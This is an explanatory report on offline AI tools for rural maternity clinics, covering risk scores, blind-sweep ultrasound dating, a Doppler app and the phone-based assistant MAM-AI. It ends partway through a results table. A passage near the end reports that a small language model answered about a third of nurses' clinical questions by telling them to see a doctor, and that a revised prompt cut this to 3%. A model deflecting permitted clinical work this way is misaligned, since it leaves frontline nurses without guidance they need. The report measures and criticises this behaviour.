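# Offline AI decision support in rural maternity care: enabling conditions, clinician override and human oversight

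## What are these tools, and what do rural maternity clinics need from them?

Offline AI decision support for maternity care is software that runs on a phone, tablet or handheld ultrasound scanner without an internet connection and gives a health worker advice, a risk estimate or a warning about a particular patient. It is a type of clinical decision support, an older and broader category. In *The mHealth clinical decision-making tools for maternal and perinatal health care*, Olomi, Manongi and colleagues (2025) reviewed phone and tablet tools for clinical decision support in sub-Saharan Africa. Their definition of decision support covers any tool that uses one patient's details to produce an assessment or recommendation for a clinician to consider, so it could include a paper chart. They found 15 phone and tablet tools in 11 countries, only one of which had reached national scale.

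The users are frontline health workers: midwives, nurses, clinical officers (who diagnose and treat without a doctor's degree) and community health workers. They see patients first, often with no doctor present. Their skill is hard to judge from their titles, because the studies that Olomi and colleagues read rarely explained how much training workers with a given title had.

### Who works in the clinic

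A rural maternity clinic may have two staff or two dozen. *Community perspectives and experiences of quality maternal and newborn care*, a study in the Papua New Guinean province of East New Britain, lists the maternity staff along one referral chain. The community health post had one nurse and one community health worker, and averaged no births. The health centre handled 39 births a month with two midwives, nine nurses, twelve community health workers and one health extension officer, a grade of clinician below doctor. A small rural hospital handled 80 births a month with five maternity staff. Doctors worked only at the two busiest hospitals.

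Other countries show the same pattern with different job titles. *Human resource challenges in health systems* found that doctors and clinical officers made up 14% of health centre staff across ten African countries, and nurses and midwives about 40%. The share of doctors and clinical officers ranged from 0.2% in Sierra Leone to 32.5% in Madagascar. *We are nurses*, a study of two rural health centres in India, describes one with 300 to 500 births a month. It had fourteen auxiliary nurse-midwives, no obstetrician, and one doctor with a standard medical degree, though the health ministry's guideline calls for five such doctors.

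Sending a woman to hospital does not guarantee that she will see a doctor straight away either. The hospitals in Benin, Malawi, Uganda and Tanzania that took part in *Towards a universal implementation of labor companionship* had no doctor on the night shift, only one on call. Many women give birth without a midwife, doctor or nurse. WHO's *Maternal mortality* (2025) reports that one is present at 73% of births in low-income countries, against about 99% in most richer countries. The world needs at least a million more midwives, according to PMNCH's *One Million More Midwives* (2026), and software is attractive partly because this shortage is not expected to end soon.

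### What goes wrong, and what has to go elsewhere

WHO estimates that about 260,000 women died during or after pregnancy and childbirth in 2023, roughly 70% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Worldwide, there were 197 deaths per 100,000 live births, compared with 346 in low-income countries and 10 in high-income countries. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports 2.3 million newborn deaths in 2024. Complications of premature birth caused 36% of these deaths, and complications during labour and delivery caused 21%. Infection was another important cause.

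*Global and regional causes of maternal deaths 2009–20* (Cresswell, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the best breakdown of why mothers die. It attributes 27% of deaths to severe bleeding, 16% to high blood pressure disorders and 7% to pregnancy-related infection. The blood pressure disorders include pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and eclampsia, the seizures it can cause. Obstructed labour, in which the baby cannot pass through the pelvis, accounts for only about 2% of deaths. Another 23% are from indirect causes, which are illnesses that pregnancy makes worse. These figures are modelled from records that cover under 4% of the maternal deaths in the period, and the estimate for bleeding ranges from 22% to 32%.

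Health planners sort maternity facilities by what they can do about such emergencies. A basic facility, in the standard list that UNFPA, the UN's population agency, reproduces in a manual for health ministries, can do seven things:

- inject antibiotics
- give drugs that make the womb contract
- give drugs against seizures
- remove a placenta by hand
- clear tissue left in the womb
- assist a vaginal birth with instruments
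- help a newborn breathe with a bag and mask

A comprehensive facility can also transfuse blood and perform a caesarean.

A midwife at a basic facility can treat an infection, start magnesium sulphate for pre-eclampsia and slow a haemorrhage, but she cannot give a blood transfusion or operate when labour is obstructed. The old list of functions included little for very premature babies beyond resuscitation with a bag and mask. An expert panel has since revised the list. *A Delphi process to build consensus* (Moxon, Wharton-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which has 25 functions across three levels of care. Thirteen of the 25 are for newborns, and one is referral.

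Many clinics do not provide all seven basic emergency obstetric functions. UNFPA reports that most national assessments find too few working emergency facilities, too few midwives, and supply shortages frequent enough to compromise care.

Clinics most need tools that help them recognise early which women and babies have to travel, and start the right treatment before they leave. Most of the tools in the review by Olomi and colleagues aim to help with this by supporting decisions about referral or how often a woman should come back. But their timing fits the causes of death less well. More than half of the bleeding deaths in the analysis by Cresswell and colleagues happened after the birth, and severe bleeding can kill a healthy woman within hours, yet 14 of the 15 tools were for antenatal or postnatal visits. A form completed in the seventh month cannot detect a haemorrhage that starts an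 hour after delivery, though at best it can help identify women who should give birth where blood transfusion is available.

### Five kinds of tool, and which of them are AI

The simplest kind is the fixed guideline app, a reference book on a screen. The nurse looks up "convulsions" and reads the protocol. The nurse enters no information about the patient, so on a strict reading of Olomi and colleagues' definition the app is not decision support, although people often call it that.

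A rule-based checklist takes findings about the patient one at a time and applies rules written in advance, such as referring a woman who has both blood pressure above a set limit and protein in her urine. The ePartogram, one of the tools in the review, is an electronic version of the chart on which midwives plot the progress of labour. If labour is prolonged enough to cross a line on the chart, the software prompts the midwife to act.

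Statistical risk scores combine several measurements into one estimate. Researchers use past patients' records to see which findings went with bad outcomes, then weight each finding accordingly. PIERS on the Move, a phone tool for pre-eclampsia, works this way. It uses symptoms and vital signs, including blood oxygen from a clip-on pulse oximeter, to help community health workers decide whether to refer a woman and whether to give medication first.

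Other models analyse ultrasound images or recordings of the fetal heartbeat. Developers train a neural network on many labelled examples, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels, instead of writing rules by hand. One use is estimating gestational age, the length of the pregnancy in weeks and days, which a midwife needs to know to tell whether a labour is premature. Some of these models work from a blind sweep, a fixed set of probe movements over the abdomen that requires no skill in reading images.

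Language-model assistants are the newest kind. A health worker types a question in ordinary words and the model writes an answer. In many designs, the software first fetches passages from a stored library of guidelines for the model to use (retrieval-augmented generation). MAM-AI, for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, works this way. Researchers have tested another assistant, EaseHealth, in Uganda. These assistants can respond to questions their designers didn't anticipate, but they can also give wrong answers that sound as confident as correct ones.

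Sources differ on which of these tools count as AI. *Artificial intelligence and the future of maternal and newborn health* (Abdi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) includes studies of any "predictive algorithm", which would cover a risk score simple enough to work out on paper. An article in Think Global Health by the former head of obstetrics at a rural Cambodian hospital uses the term even more broadly. It describes QUALMAT, a system used in Ghana and Tanzania, as AI-assisted, although the system guided staff through the care steps that WHO recommends and would be a checklist by most definitions.

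A more useful test is whether a person wrote the rule or a computer derived it from data. By this test, guideline apps and checklists are not AI, while image models and language models are. Risk scores are borderline because their weights come from data, but the whole formula may fit on a card. The distinction matters because a clinician who doubts a checklist can read the rule and challenge it. A neural network has no readable rule, so the only way to find its errors is to test it on patients whose condition is already known. Real products also combine these types, for example by putting a risk score inside a checklist or a language model on top of a guideline library. A health ministry that buys an "AI tool" may therefore be getting mostly a checklist, which is not necessarily a worse purchase.

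### How offline is offline?

ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunication agency, estimates that two billion people do not use the internet. In rural areas 63% of people are online, compared with 82% in towns, and in low-income countries only 32% are. Lack of signal is only part of the reason, since 97% of the world's population lives within range of at least a 3G network. Cost is another part. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan takes 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual affordability target. Even where there is coverage, the connection may not be reliable in a particular delivery room at night.

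These tools fall into three types, depending on how much they rely on a network connection. An on-device tool does all its computation on the phone, tablet or scanner and sends nothing to a server. An offline-first tool also works fully without a connection, but exchanges data or updates when one is available. A server-dependent tool sends the patient's details to a server for processing, so it gives no advice when the network is down.

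Published descriptions often don't make clear which of the three a tool is. Olomi and colleagues found that four of their 15 tools stored data only on the device and seven stored it both on the device and online, but they found no information on the other four. Even an app that keeps its records on the phone may need a server to work out the advice. One product can also combine online and offline functions. Health workers using PANDA, an antenatal app in the same review, sent alerts to referral hospitals, which requires a network even if the assessment behind the alert does not.

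Software that addresses pregnant women directly is a separate field. Text-message services remind women of appointments or explain danger signs, and chatbots answer their questions. Women act on this advice without a health worker interpreting it, so questions about how clinicians weigh advice do not arise in the same way. Some tools belong to both fields. Several in the review advise staff and also send appointment reminders, and the assistant described in *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026), built for Nigeria, serves mothers, caregivers and community health workers. It offers education and advice on when to seek care, and is designed not to diagnose or prescribe. Its relevance to clinicians' tools is mainly technical, as evidence of how well a small language model answers maternity questions on an ordinary phone.

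### Right and wrong outputs

A flag is an output that marks a patient as possibly at risk, or a plan as possibly wrong. Suppose a tool screens women for pre-eclampsia at an antenatal clinic. A false alarm is a flag on a healthy woman, and a missed case is a woman who has the condition but isn't flagged. In a rural clinic, a false alarm may make a family spend a day travelling and use money it had saved for the birth, while a missed case can lead to a death.

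Sensitivity is the share of women with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of women without it whom the tool does not flag. A highly sensitive tool therefore misses few cases, and a highly specific one raises few false alarms. Developers can usually raise one only by lowering the other, because both depend on the threshold they set for a flag.

When a tool flags a woman, the nurse needs to know how likely the woman is to be ill. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, measures this; sensitivity and specificity do not. It depends on how common the condition is among the clinic's patients as well as on the tool. If the same software is moved from a referral hospital, where many women have the condition, to a village clinic, where few do, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms, even if its sensitivity and specificity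 stay the same.

An override is a clinician's decision to act against the tool's output. A midwife can override the tool by keeping a flagged woman at the clinic or by referring a woman it rated low-risk.

In a large hospital, a colleague may well object if a clinician unwisely overrides the tool or unwisely follows it. But this safeguard can fail even there. The Cambodian obstetrician in Think Global Health recalls a woman bleeding into the tissue around the vagina after a birth in 2016. A colleague tried for more than two hours to stop the bleeding before phoning for help, although the obstetrician lived minutes away. The article argues that a software warning would have changed nothing because no one had defined who should call whom, and "the flag would just fade away" with nobody in authority watching.

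A health post with one nurse and one community health worker has no specialist to telephone. An offline tool can advise them, but no specialist is there to catch its errors. The tool also has fewer ways to recover from a poor search because, as Okenla and colleagues point out, it cannot look on the internet when the passage it finds in its stored library is a poor match. The nurse is the only check on the tool, and can examine the woman and ask her questions, but the clinic installed the tool because its staff lacked specialist knowledge.

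## How do offline risk scores and ultrasound models produce a flag?

A nurse who has to judge a flag alone can do so better if she knows how the software produced it. She can follow every step of a simple risk score. miniPIERS, the score used in the PIERS on the Move phone tool, estimates the chance that a pregnant woman with high blood pressure will die or have a serious complication within 48 hours. Payne, Hutcheon and colleagues (2014), in *A Risk Prediction Model for the Assessment and Triage of Women*, derived it from data on 2,081 women in hospitals in Brazil, Fiji, Pakistan, South Africa and Uganda.

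Only one of the women died within 48 hours, so in practice the score predicts complications. About half of the 261 women who had complications needed a blood transfusion. A high score is therefore partly a warning that the woman may need a transfusion, which a basic facility cannot provide.

### One patient through the miniPIERS equation

Payne and colleagues considered only findings that a health worker could collect in a woman's home. They chose systolic pressure, the upper blood pressure number, partly because a worker with little training can estimate it by feeling the pulse at the wrist. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to decide how much each finding should count.

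Each finding adds to or subtracts from a running total, L. The last step turns L into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The table below lists every term and applies it to an invented patient. She is 34 weeks into her first pregnancy and has a headache and shortness of breath. Her systolic pressure is 160, and her urine dipstick reading is 3+ for protein. In the table, "ln" means the natural logarithm.

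| Finding | Term in the equation | This patient | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −5.77 | – | −5.770 |
| Has given birth before | −0.298 if yes | No | 0 |
| Length of pregnancy | −1.07 × ln(weeks) | 34 | −3.773 |
| Systolic blood pressure | +1.34 × ln(mmHg) | 160 | +6.801 |
| Protein in urine | 2+: −0.218; 3+: +0.424; 4+: +0.512 | 3+ | +0.424 |
| Vaginal bleeding with abdominal pain | +1.18 if yes | No | 0 |
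| Headache or disturbed vision | +0.422 if yes | Yes | +0.422 |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | +0.847 if yes | Yes | +0.847 |
| Total | | | −1.049 |

A total of −1.049 gives a probability of 26%. Payne and colleagues count 25% or more as high risk and suggest taking these women to a facility with emergency obstetric care. They suggest closer monitoring for women above 15%. Even the cheapest smartphone can do this arithmetic instantly without a connection.

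Our patient's risk is only just high enough for the tool to flag her. If the nurse forgets to ask about her breathing, her calculated risk is 13%, which is below both thresholds. If the cuff reads 150 instead of 160, it is 24% and the tool does not flag her. The same happens if she is really 38 weeks pregnant.

Because the rule is readable, a clinician can also see where it is odd. A dipstick reading of 2+ slightly lowers the predicted risk compared with less protein or none, which is almost certainly noise because the uncertainty range for this term includes no effect. The small weight on blood pressure matters more. A rise from 140 to 180 adds less to the total than a headache does. A woman at 38 weeks with a pressure of 180, one previous birth, no symptoms and no protein in her urine scores under 5%. One likely reason is that the women in the study already had a blood pressure disorder,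 and 94% of them received drugs to lower their blood pressure. The score estimates which of these women would have complications under hospital care, so a pressure of 180 needs treatment even when the score is low.

### What the threshold catches

At the 25% threshold, the score flagged 256 women, of whom 108 had a complication within 48 hours. Its positive predictive value was 42%, which is respectable for a tool without laboratory tests. But 153 of the 261 women who had a complication scored below the threshold, so sensitivity was only 41%. Lowering the threshold to 15% would have flagged 555 women, including 164 of the 261 with complications.

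Payne and colleagues also report that the score classified 85.5% of women correctly. A tool that never flagged anyone would have classified 87% correctly, because that share of the women had no complication.

The area under the curve (AUC) is a better summary. It is the probability that a woman who goes on to have a complication scores higher than a woman who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. miniPIERS had an AUC of 0.77 across all five countries. It was 0.76 in Pakistan, which supplied half the women, and 0.66 in Uganda, where the uncertainty range extends almost to 0.5. Only 19 of the Ugandan women had a complication, which is too few to tell whether the score works less well there.

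Researchers have since tried to strengthen it in two ways. One was to add a measurement of blood oxygen. *Preventing deaths due to the hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* describes this extended version. In the South African and Pakistani data used for that version, women with oxygen saturation below 93% had 30 times the risk of those above 97%.

The other approach was to let the risk score change from day to day. Yang, Montgomery-Csobán and colleagues (2026), in *Development and External Validation of Mini PIERSdynamic Model*, trained a successor on repeated measurements from women with pre-eclampsia. It uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, so it no longer has a readable formula. It has shown no clear gain so far. In a separate group of 735 women, its AUC stayed around 0.70, and on the first day it placed 80% of them in the "moderate" band, which gives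 a nurse little guidance.

The data were also poorly suited to the model's purpose. More than half of the blood pressure values were missing, so the researchers filled them in statistically. They built the model for low-resource settings, but the typical woman in the data lived in a country with 12 or 13 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, a small fraction of the rate in low-income countries.

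### From a sweep of the probe to an age in days

miniPIERS takes the length of the pregnancy as given. In a rural clinic this is often an estimate from the date of the woman's last period, which she may not remember well if she first comes late in pregnancy. Ultrasound gives a better answer, but conventional scanning needs someone who can find the baby's head, abdomen and thigh bone on the screen and measure them.

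The blind sweep removes the need for that skill. It began as a way to get expert readings at a distance. In a project called Imaging the World, non-specialists recorded six standard sweeps and experts elsewhere reviewed the videos, according to Bhandari, Poudel and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis*. Later projects replaced the distant expert with a neural network.

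*A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* (Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues, 2022) describes how an ultrasound model works on a phone. The team came from Google, the University of North Carolina (UNC) and the University of Zambia. The operator moves the probe over the abdomen along six fixed paths, three vertical and three horizontal, taking about ten seconds for each.

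The software cuts each sweep into 24-frame clips, each about a second long. For each clip, a neural network estimates gestational age in days and how uncertain that estimate is. It does not measure the head or the thigh bone. The developers trained it on videos from pregnancies whose gestational age they already knew.

A clip that shows the baby's head is worth more than one that shows only fluid or bowel, so the software weights each estimate by its certainty. If clip i gives age xᵢ with variance σᵢ², the final estimate is

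age = Σ(xᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

Suppose one clip gives an estimate of 200 days with a standard deviation of 4, and a less clear one gives 214 days with a standard deviation of 10. The weighted estimate is 202 days, compared with a plain average of 207, because the clearer clip counts about six times as much.

A rule, such as one that classes labour before 37 weeks as premature, turns a gestational age in days into a flag. An error of four days makes no difference at 30 weeks, but at 36 weeks and 5 days it can change whether the rule raises a flag.

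The system's second network takes a whole sweep and outputs the probability that the baby is not head-down, a position that makes birth more dangerous. The software combines the outputs from the sweeps and raises a flag if the result passes a threshold. Gomes and colleagues set this threshold where sensitivity and specificity were equal in a separate set of women.

Among 613 women in the third trimester, 65 had a baby that was not head-down. The model detected these cases with 94% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In the subset that novices scanned, it detected all 21 cases, though with so few the true sensitivity could be as low as 84%.

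More than 10% of the babies in the test were not head-down, while Gomes and colleagues put the usual share near the due date at up to 3–4%. About four in five flags were correct in the test, but only a little over half would be correct at the usual rate. A midwife can check such a flag by feeling the abdomen, but she cannot check an estimate in days that way.

Both networks ran together on four Android phones that cost less than $250 refurbished in 2022. Results came within a second of a sweep ending when phones used their graphics processor. With the main processor alone, results took about two seconds with a software library that speeds up neural networks, and 10 to 14 seconds without it.

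### How software rejects a bad sweep

The certainty measure can also serve as a quality check. In the videos that Gomes and colleagues held back for testing, clips with low certainty had larger errors. In the low-certainty examples they show, the baby was out of view. A phone could therefore prompt the operator to repeat a sweep while the woman is still lying down. The team proposed this use but did not test whether novices improve when prompted.

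A model may not report low certainty when a sweep looks clear but follows the wrong path. Bhandari and colleagues studied three such mistakes: moving the probe in the wrong direction, holding it the wrong way round, and stopping too early. The order in which the head and bottom appear helps to tell a head-down baby from a breech, and a vertical sweep played backwards reverses that order.

The researchers took ultrasound sweeps from 1,250 women in Chapel Hill and Lusaka and used a computer to add faults to some of them. In the test set of 200 women, they left half of the sweeps unchanged and added one, two or all three types of fault to the rest. A model that classified babies as head-down or not was right for 75% of the women in this test set.

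They then trained other models to detect the faults. These recognised a reversed sweep with 97% accuracy, a flipped probe with nearly 100%, and an incomplete sweep with 89%. When they replaced each flagged sweep with its original, accuracy rose from 75% to 85% for the baby's position and from 89.5% to 93% for the placenta's position.

The simulation probably overstates the gain, because it assumed that a second attempt would be a perfect copy of a good sweep. A nurse who held the probe backwards once may do so again. The simulation also left out poor contact with the skin and shadows in the image, and nobody knows how common the three mistakes are in clinics. But *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* (Kumari and Meena, 2026) reports that about one sweep in six in a Sierra Leone pilot was not good enough to interpret, so some kind of check would still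 be useful.

### How many days off?

Three studies have tested blind sweeps by operators with little or no ultrasound experience. In the first, by Gomes and colleagues, novices in Zambia performed the sweeps after eight hours of training, while sonographers performed them in the American part of the study.

Jeffrey Stringer's team at UNC ran the second, using a Butterfly iQ+ handheld probe with the team's model built into its software. Medical Xpress' *Research validates AI-powered gestational age calculator for global pregnancy care* (2023) reports that they recruited 400 women in early pregnancy, 200 each from the United States and Zambia. Expert sonographers first dated each pregnancy by measuring the embryo, which is the most reliable method. The women came back on random dates, when a novice did the blind sweeps and an expert did a conventional scan on a high-end machine. Neither knew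 the true date. AuntMinnie's *AI-powered ultrasound tool aids novices in obstetric imaging* gives the results, which JAMA published in August 2024.

In the third study, published in July 2026, Angelica Willis of Google Research and colleagues took a model trained on the earlier UNC data and tested it in two new cities, Chicago and Nairobi. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* summarises the study.

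| Study and setting | Operators and training | Women | Average error, blind sweep (days) | Average error, expert scan (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, UNC and Zambia, standard machine | Sonographers | 406 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Google, UNC and Zambia, handheld probe | Sonographers | 104 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Google, UNC and Zambia, standard machine | Novices, 8 hours | 112 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Google, UNC and Zambia, handheld probe | Novices, 8 hours | 56 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
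| UNC and Butterfly, weeks 14–27 | Novices, one day | 400 recruited | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Chicago, weeks 16–36 | Two novices, handout and short demonstration | 192 | 4.1 | 4.5 (both cities) |
| Nairobi, weeks 16–36 | Three novices, 6 hours | 193 | 4.3 | 4.5 (both cities) |

On average, a person with a day's training or less gets within about three to five days of the true date, roughly as close as an expert. Three studies agree on this, but some individual errors are larger. In the Butterfly study, 90.7% of the novices' estimates were within a week of the true date, so for about one woman in eleven the estimate was off by more. The experts did little better, at 92.5%. Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) reports that errors of more than two weeks were very rare with either method.

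The 2022 study has the least data on the combination closest to a rural clinic's, a novice using a handheld probe. Gomes and colleagues had decided in advance that the blind sweep would pass if its average error was less than a day worse than the expert scan's. It passed for novices when they pooled both kinds of machine, and for the handheld probe when they pooled both kinds of operator. For novices using the handheld probe, the difference was 0.4 days, but the uncertainty range ran up to 1.7 days, so the sample of 56 women was too small to show whether the sweep met the standard. The Butterfly study tested the same combination on a larger group and largely fills this gap for the middle of pregnancy.

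Estimates of gestational age are less certain in late pregnancy because babies of the same age differ more in size as they grow. In the 2022 study, errors rose with each month of pregnancy for both the expert scan and the blind sweep, though less steeply for the blind sweep. Gomes and colleagues had very few videos from after 37 weeks. These studies are therefore least useful for women who first come to the clinic in their ninth month, whose dates are the least certain.

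Clinics should also expect worse results than the published averages. *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a pooled error of 2.55 days for blind-sweep videos. None of the novice groups in the table had an error that small. According to Kumari and Meena, only one of the 17 studies in the review came from a low- or middle-income country.

### A Doppler and a phone camera in Guatemala

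Imaging ultrasound probes are still expensive for midwives who travel from home to home. In rural Guatemala, midwives use a cheaper one-dimensional Doppler device that picks up the movement of the baby's heart as sound. *Edge AI for Real-time Fetal Assessment in Rural Guatemala* (Katebi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes the phone app that goes with it. The midwife records the Doppler signal, photographs the screen of a blood pressure monitor and notes the woman's symptoms.

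All the analysis runs on the phone, a Google Pixel 6a. One neural network labels each 3.75-second piece of the Doppler signal as good, poor, interference, talking or silent. The app updates the label every second, so the midwife can move the Doppler device until the signal improves.

A simpler method then calculates the heart rate. The software slides a copy of the signal along the original to find the delay at which the two match best. A delay of 0.43 seconds means the heart is beating about 140 times a minute. Another network uses ten good pieces to estimate gestational age from the way the heartbeat changes as the baby develops. For blood pressure, one model locates the monitor's display in the photograph and another reads the digits.

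The average errors of 0.04 beats per minute for heart rate and a few millionths of a week for gestational age are differences between the phone's estimates and a laptop's estimates from the same recording. They show that the models give nearly the same results on both devices, which developers do need to check, but not that either device's estimates are correct. The nearest evidence on accuracy against a reference is for AutoFHR, a separate model for the same kind of Doppler signal. Kumari and Meena report that its typical error was 2.2 to 2.8 beats per minute.

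The app's average error in reading systolic pressure was small, at 1.15 mmHg, but the errors had a standard deviation of 8.7 mmHg. This combination arises when most readings are exact and a few are badly wrong, as happens when software misreads a digit. If the app read 160 as 100, it would miss a woman with dangerously high pressure. The photographs in the test had an average systolic pressure of 104, and few can have shown dangerously high pressure, so the test barely tested the app on the readings that matter most.

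Thirty-nine midwives were using the app in 2024, caring for about 700 women at any one time. Katebi and colleagues say that designing it with the midwives made visits shorter and diagnosis better, but they give no figures for either. They also don't give a rule for turning the heart rate, blood pressure and symptoms into a decision to refer. The pilot shows that midwives will use such an app on home visits, but the paper doesn't measure its effect on the women's health.

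### Why a good model gets worse in a new place

A model learns from particular patients, machines and operators. When any of these changes, its errors can grow without any sign on the screen.

The simplest difference between groups of patients is how common the complication is. Payne and colleagues tested miniPIERS on 1,300 women in hospitals in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, where 6.5% had a complication within 48 hours, compared with 12.5% in the original group. They first had to lower the constant in the equation to match the lower rate. A correction of roughly that size reduces the predicted risk for the patient in the worked example from 26% to 15%, although nothing about her has changed. The AUC also fell, from 0.77 to 0.71, and changing the constant can't fix that because it moves every woman's score in the same direction without changing their order.

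A village clinic may need its own correction to the miniPIERS risk score. The researchers developed the score using data only from hospital patients, and they used the worst value that staff recorded in the first 24 hours. A community health worker who visits once has a single reading, which on average will be less alarming than the worst of several. Payne and colleagues acknowledged this difference and called for the score to be tested on data from community health workers.

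Ultrasound models can misdate pregnancies because babies grow differently in different places. Gupta, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging applications of artificial intelligence for obstetric ultrasound* that some regions in the Global South have more babies who are small for their age, and that only 22% of the study locations they reviewed were in low- or middle-income countries. A model that has learned what a well-grown baby looks like at 32 weeks may date a small 34-week baby at 32 weeks. The nurse would then see a normal 32-week pregnancy and miss both the correct date and the poor growth.

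The 2022 results offer weak evidence of this. When novices in Zambia used the handheld probe, the model dated pregnancies 3.8 days too young on average, and the expert scans dated them 3.4 days too young. Smaller babies could explain both errors, but so could mistakes in the first scan, which was the only source of the "true" date in Zambia.

The probe matters because a network works from pixels. Cheap probes give coarser images, and two machines may show the same head at different sizes unless the software accounts for how many millimetres each pixel covers. Bhandari and colleagues therefore rescaled every video to 0.75 millimetres per pixel before training. Gomes and colleagues measured the remaining effect and found that using the handheld probe added about 0.7 days to the error, which is real but small. Katebi and colleagues found a similar dependence on equipment in Guatemala, where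 models built for a particular Doppler device or blood pressure monitor did better than general ones.

The Butterfly team avoided the issue by tying the model to a single probe. Buyers of that probe can therefore put more trust in the published accuracy, but they can infer little from it about how the model would perform with another probe. The difference between the novices' error and the experts' still varied, at 0.7 days among women with a body mass index of 30 or more, compared with 0.2 days overall.

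The operator's effect is harder to study, because other conditions usually change along with the operator. Gomes and colleagues found no clear difference between sweeps by novices and by sonographers. But all their novices worked in Zambia and the main group of sonographers in the United States, so the comparison mixes the effect of skill with that of the population. The Chicago and Nairobi study has the same problem. The software rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago, where operators had a handout and a demonstration, and 1.8% in Nairobi, where they had six hours of practice. Longer training is the obvious explanation, but with only five operators in all, one less skilled operator could account for much of the difference.

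That study is still the best test of how the model performs in a new place. The first two studies took place in Chapel Hill and Lusaka, the same cities that had supplied the training videos. Willis and colleagues adjusted the older model with data from 120 women in Chicago before the main test. They made no such adjustment for Nairobi, yet the model was only 0.2 days less accurate there than in Chicago. A clinic elsewhere in Kenya has some reason to expect similar results, but a clinic in a region where many more babies are small has less reason to.

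*Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a plan to test a different tool, ScanNav FetalCheck, in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Its developers tried to account for variety by training it on two million images from Australia, India and Britain. Kumari and Meena report that its estimates on stored images were off by only 1.7 days at 14 to 18 weeks, but in the new study health workers will use the tool themselves.

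The Butterfly tool has moved further, into routine care. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the tool in March 2026 and that nurses, midwives and clinical officers now use it in six antenatal clinics around Lusaka. The study is tracking whether staff carry out the scans as planned, note the due date and explain it to the woman. The programme also gives the clinics supervision, technical support and mobile data, so good results there would not show how the tool performs in a clinic without them.

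## How good are language-model assistants that run entirely on a phone?

A language-model assistant's reply is much harder to score than an ultrasound model's estimate, which researchers can check against a date they already know. This is partly because a reply can be correct but too vague to use.

The most detailed evidence is on MAM-AI, the Zanzibar assistant, which runs entirely on an Android device. Nurses provide the midwifery care in Zanzibar's public clinics, according to *MAM\*AI*, a project page from the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute. Many lack midwifery training that meets international standards, and the guidelines that could help them are long.

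*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested the assistant on thousands of written questions. The team also planned a study with nurse-midwives, but a funding delay prevented it, so nobody knows yet how the assistant performs in a clinic. Okenla and colleagues cite the paper's preprint as withdrawn and give no reason. Ren has published the code and the test questions, so other researchers can rerun the tests.

### One question through MAM-AI

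Ren gives the full record of one question, in which a nurse asks which treatments are recommended for a 20-year-old woman with severe nausea in the second trimester of her first pregnancy.

A small model called EmbeddingGemma first turns the question into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a question about nausea can match a passage about vomiting. The device already holds a list for each of 63,650 passages from 87 documents, including WHO and British guidelines and Tanzanian national standards.

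The software then compares the question's list, q, with each passage's list, p:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if each list had two numbers instead of 768, a question at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a passage at (4, 3) and 0 to one at (4, −3).

The prompt, the text that the language model receives, contains the question, some standing instructions and the three most similar passages, each labelled with its document and page. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, then writes the answer. The instructions require it to put a passage's number after any statement taken from it.

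For the woman with severe nausea, the best match was a section on managing severe vomiting. The answer was that the nurse should get her to hospital without delay. It also listed urine tests, blood tests, an ultrasound scan and three anti-sickness drugs.

Ren then repeated the question about the same woman, replacing "severe nausea" with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical name for severe vomiting in pregnancy. This time the software fetched a general passage, a definition and a student exercise. The new answer was only that "an antiemetic will be given", with no drug named. The better section was in the library both times, but a nurse who used the correct medical term would have missed it.

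Ren treats the first answer as the good one, but that answer never mentions fluids, a serious omission because a woman who cannot stop vomiting needs them. The second answer recommends intravenous fluids and thiamine. Its only citation, for advice about the steroid prednisolone, points to the study exercise instead of the passage that contained the advice.

### What the scores measure

The main test used 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. The cases go well beyond maternity care, with one about burns and another about a child choking on a coin. Each case comes with a list of key facts from physicians, and an answer's score is the share of those facts it conveys.

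A language model, gpt-oss-120b, did the scoring. Ren first compared its marks with physicians' marks on 6,853 judgements from another test. It accepted about a third of the points that physicians had marked as missing and rejected some that they had accepted. These errors partly cancelled out, so its overall pass rate was close to theirs. But no clinician has checked its safety ratings or reviewed MAM-AI's answers.

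In about a third of cases, Gemma 4 answered a plain prompt by telling the nurse to see a doctor. This may be sensible advice for a patient at home, but the nurse may be the most senior person in the building. Ren rewrote the prompt to tell the model that its reader is a clinician and that it must give the first steps of treatment before any advice to refer. "See a doctor" replies fell from 33% to 3%, and the share of key facts included in the answers doubled.

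The table compares Gemma 4 with Gemma 3n, an earlier Google model of the same size, and with Qwen3.5, a model about a hundred times larger that needs a server. The third prompt adds a fixed order of steps for the consultation. All three models received retrieved passages.

| Model | Prompt | Key facts conveyed | "See a doctor" replies | Potentially harmful answers | Dangerous answers (of 312) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
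| Gemma 4 | Plain | 14% | 32.7% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 | New (used in the app) | 28% | 3.2% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 4 | New, with consultation steps | 34% | 1.6% | 17.0% | 0 |
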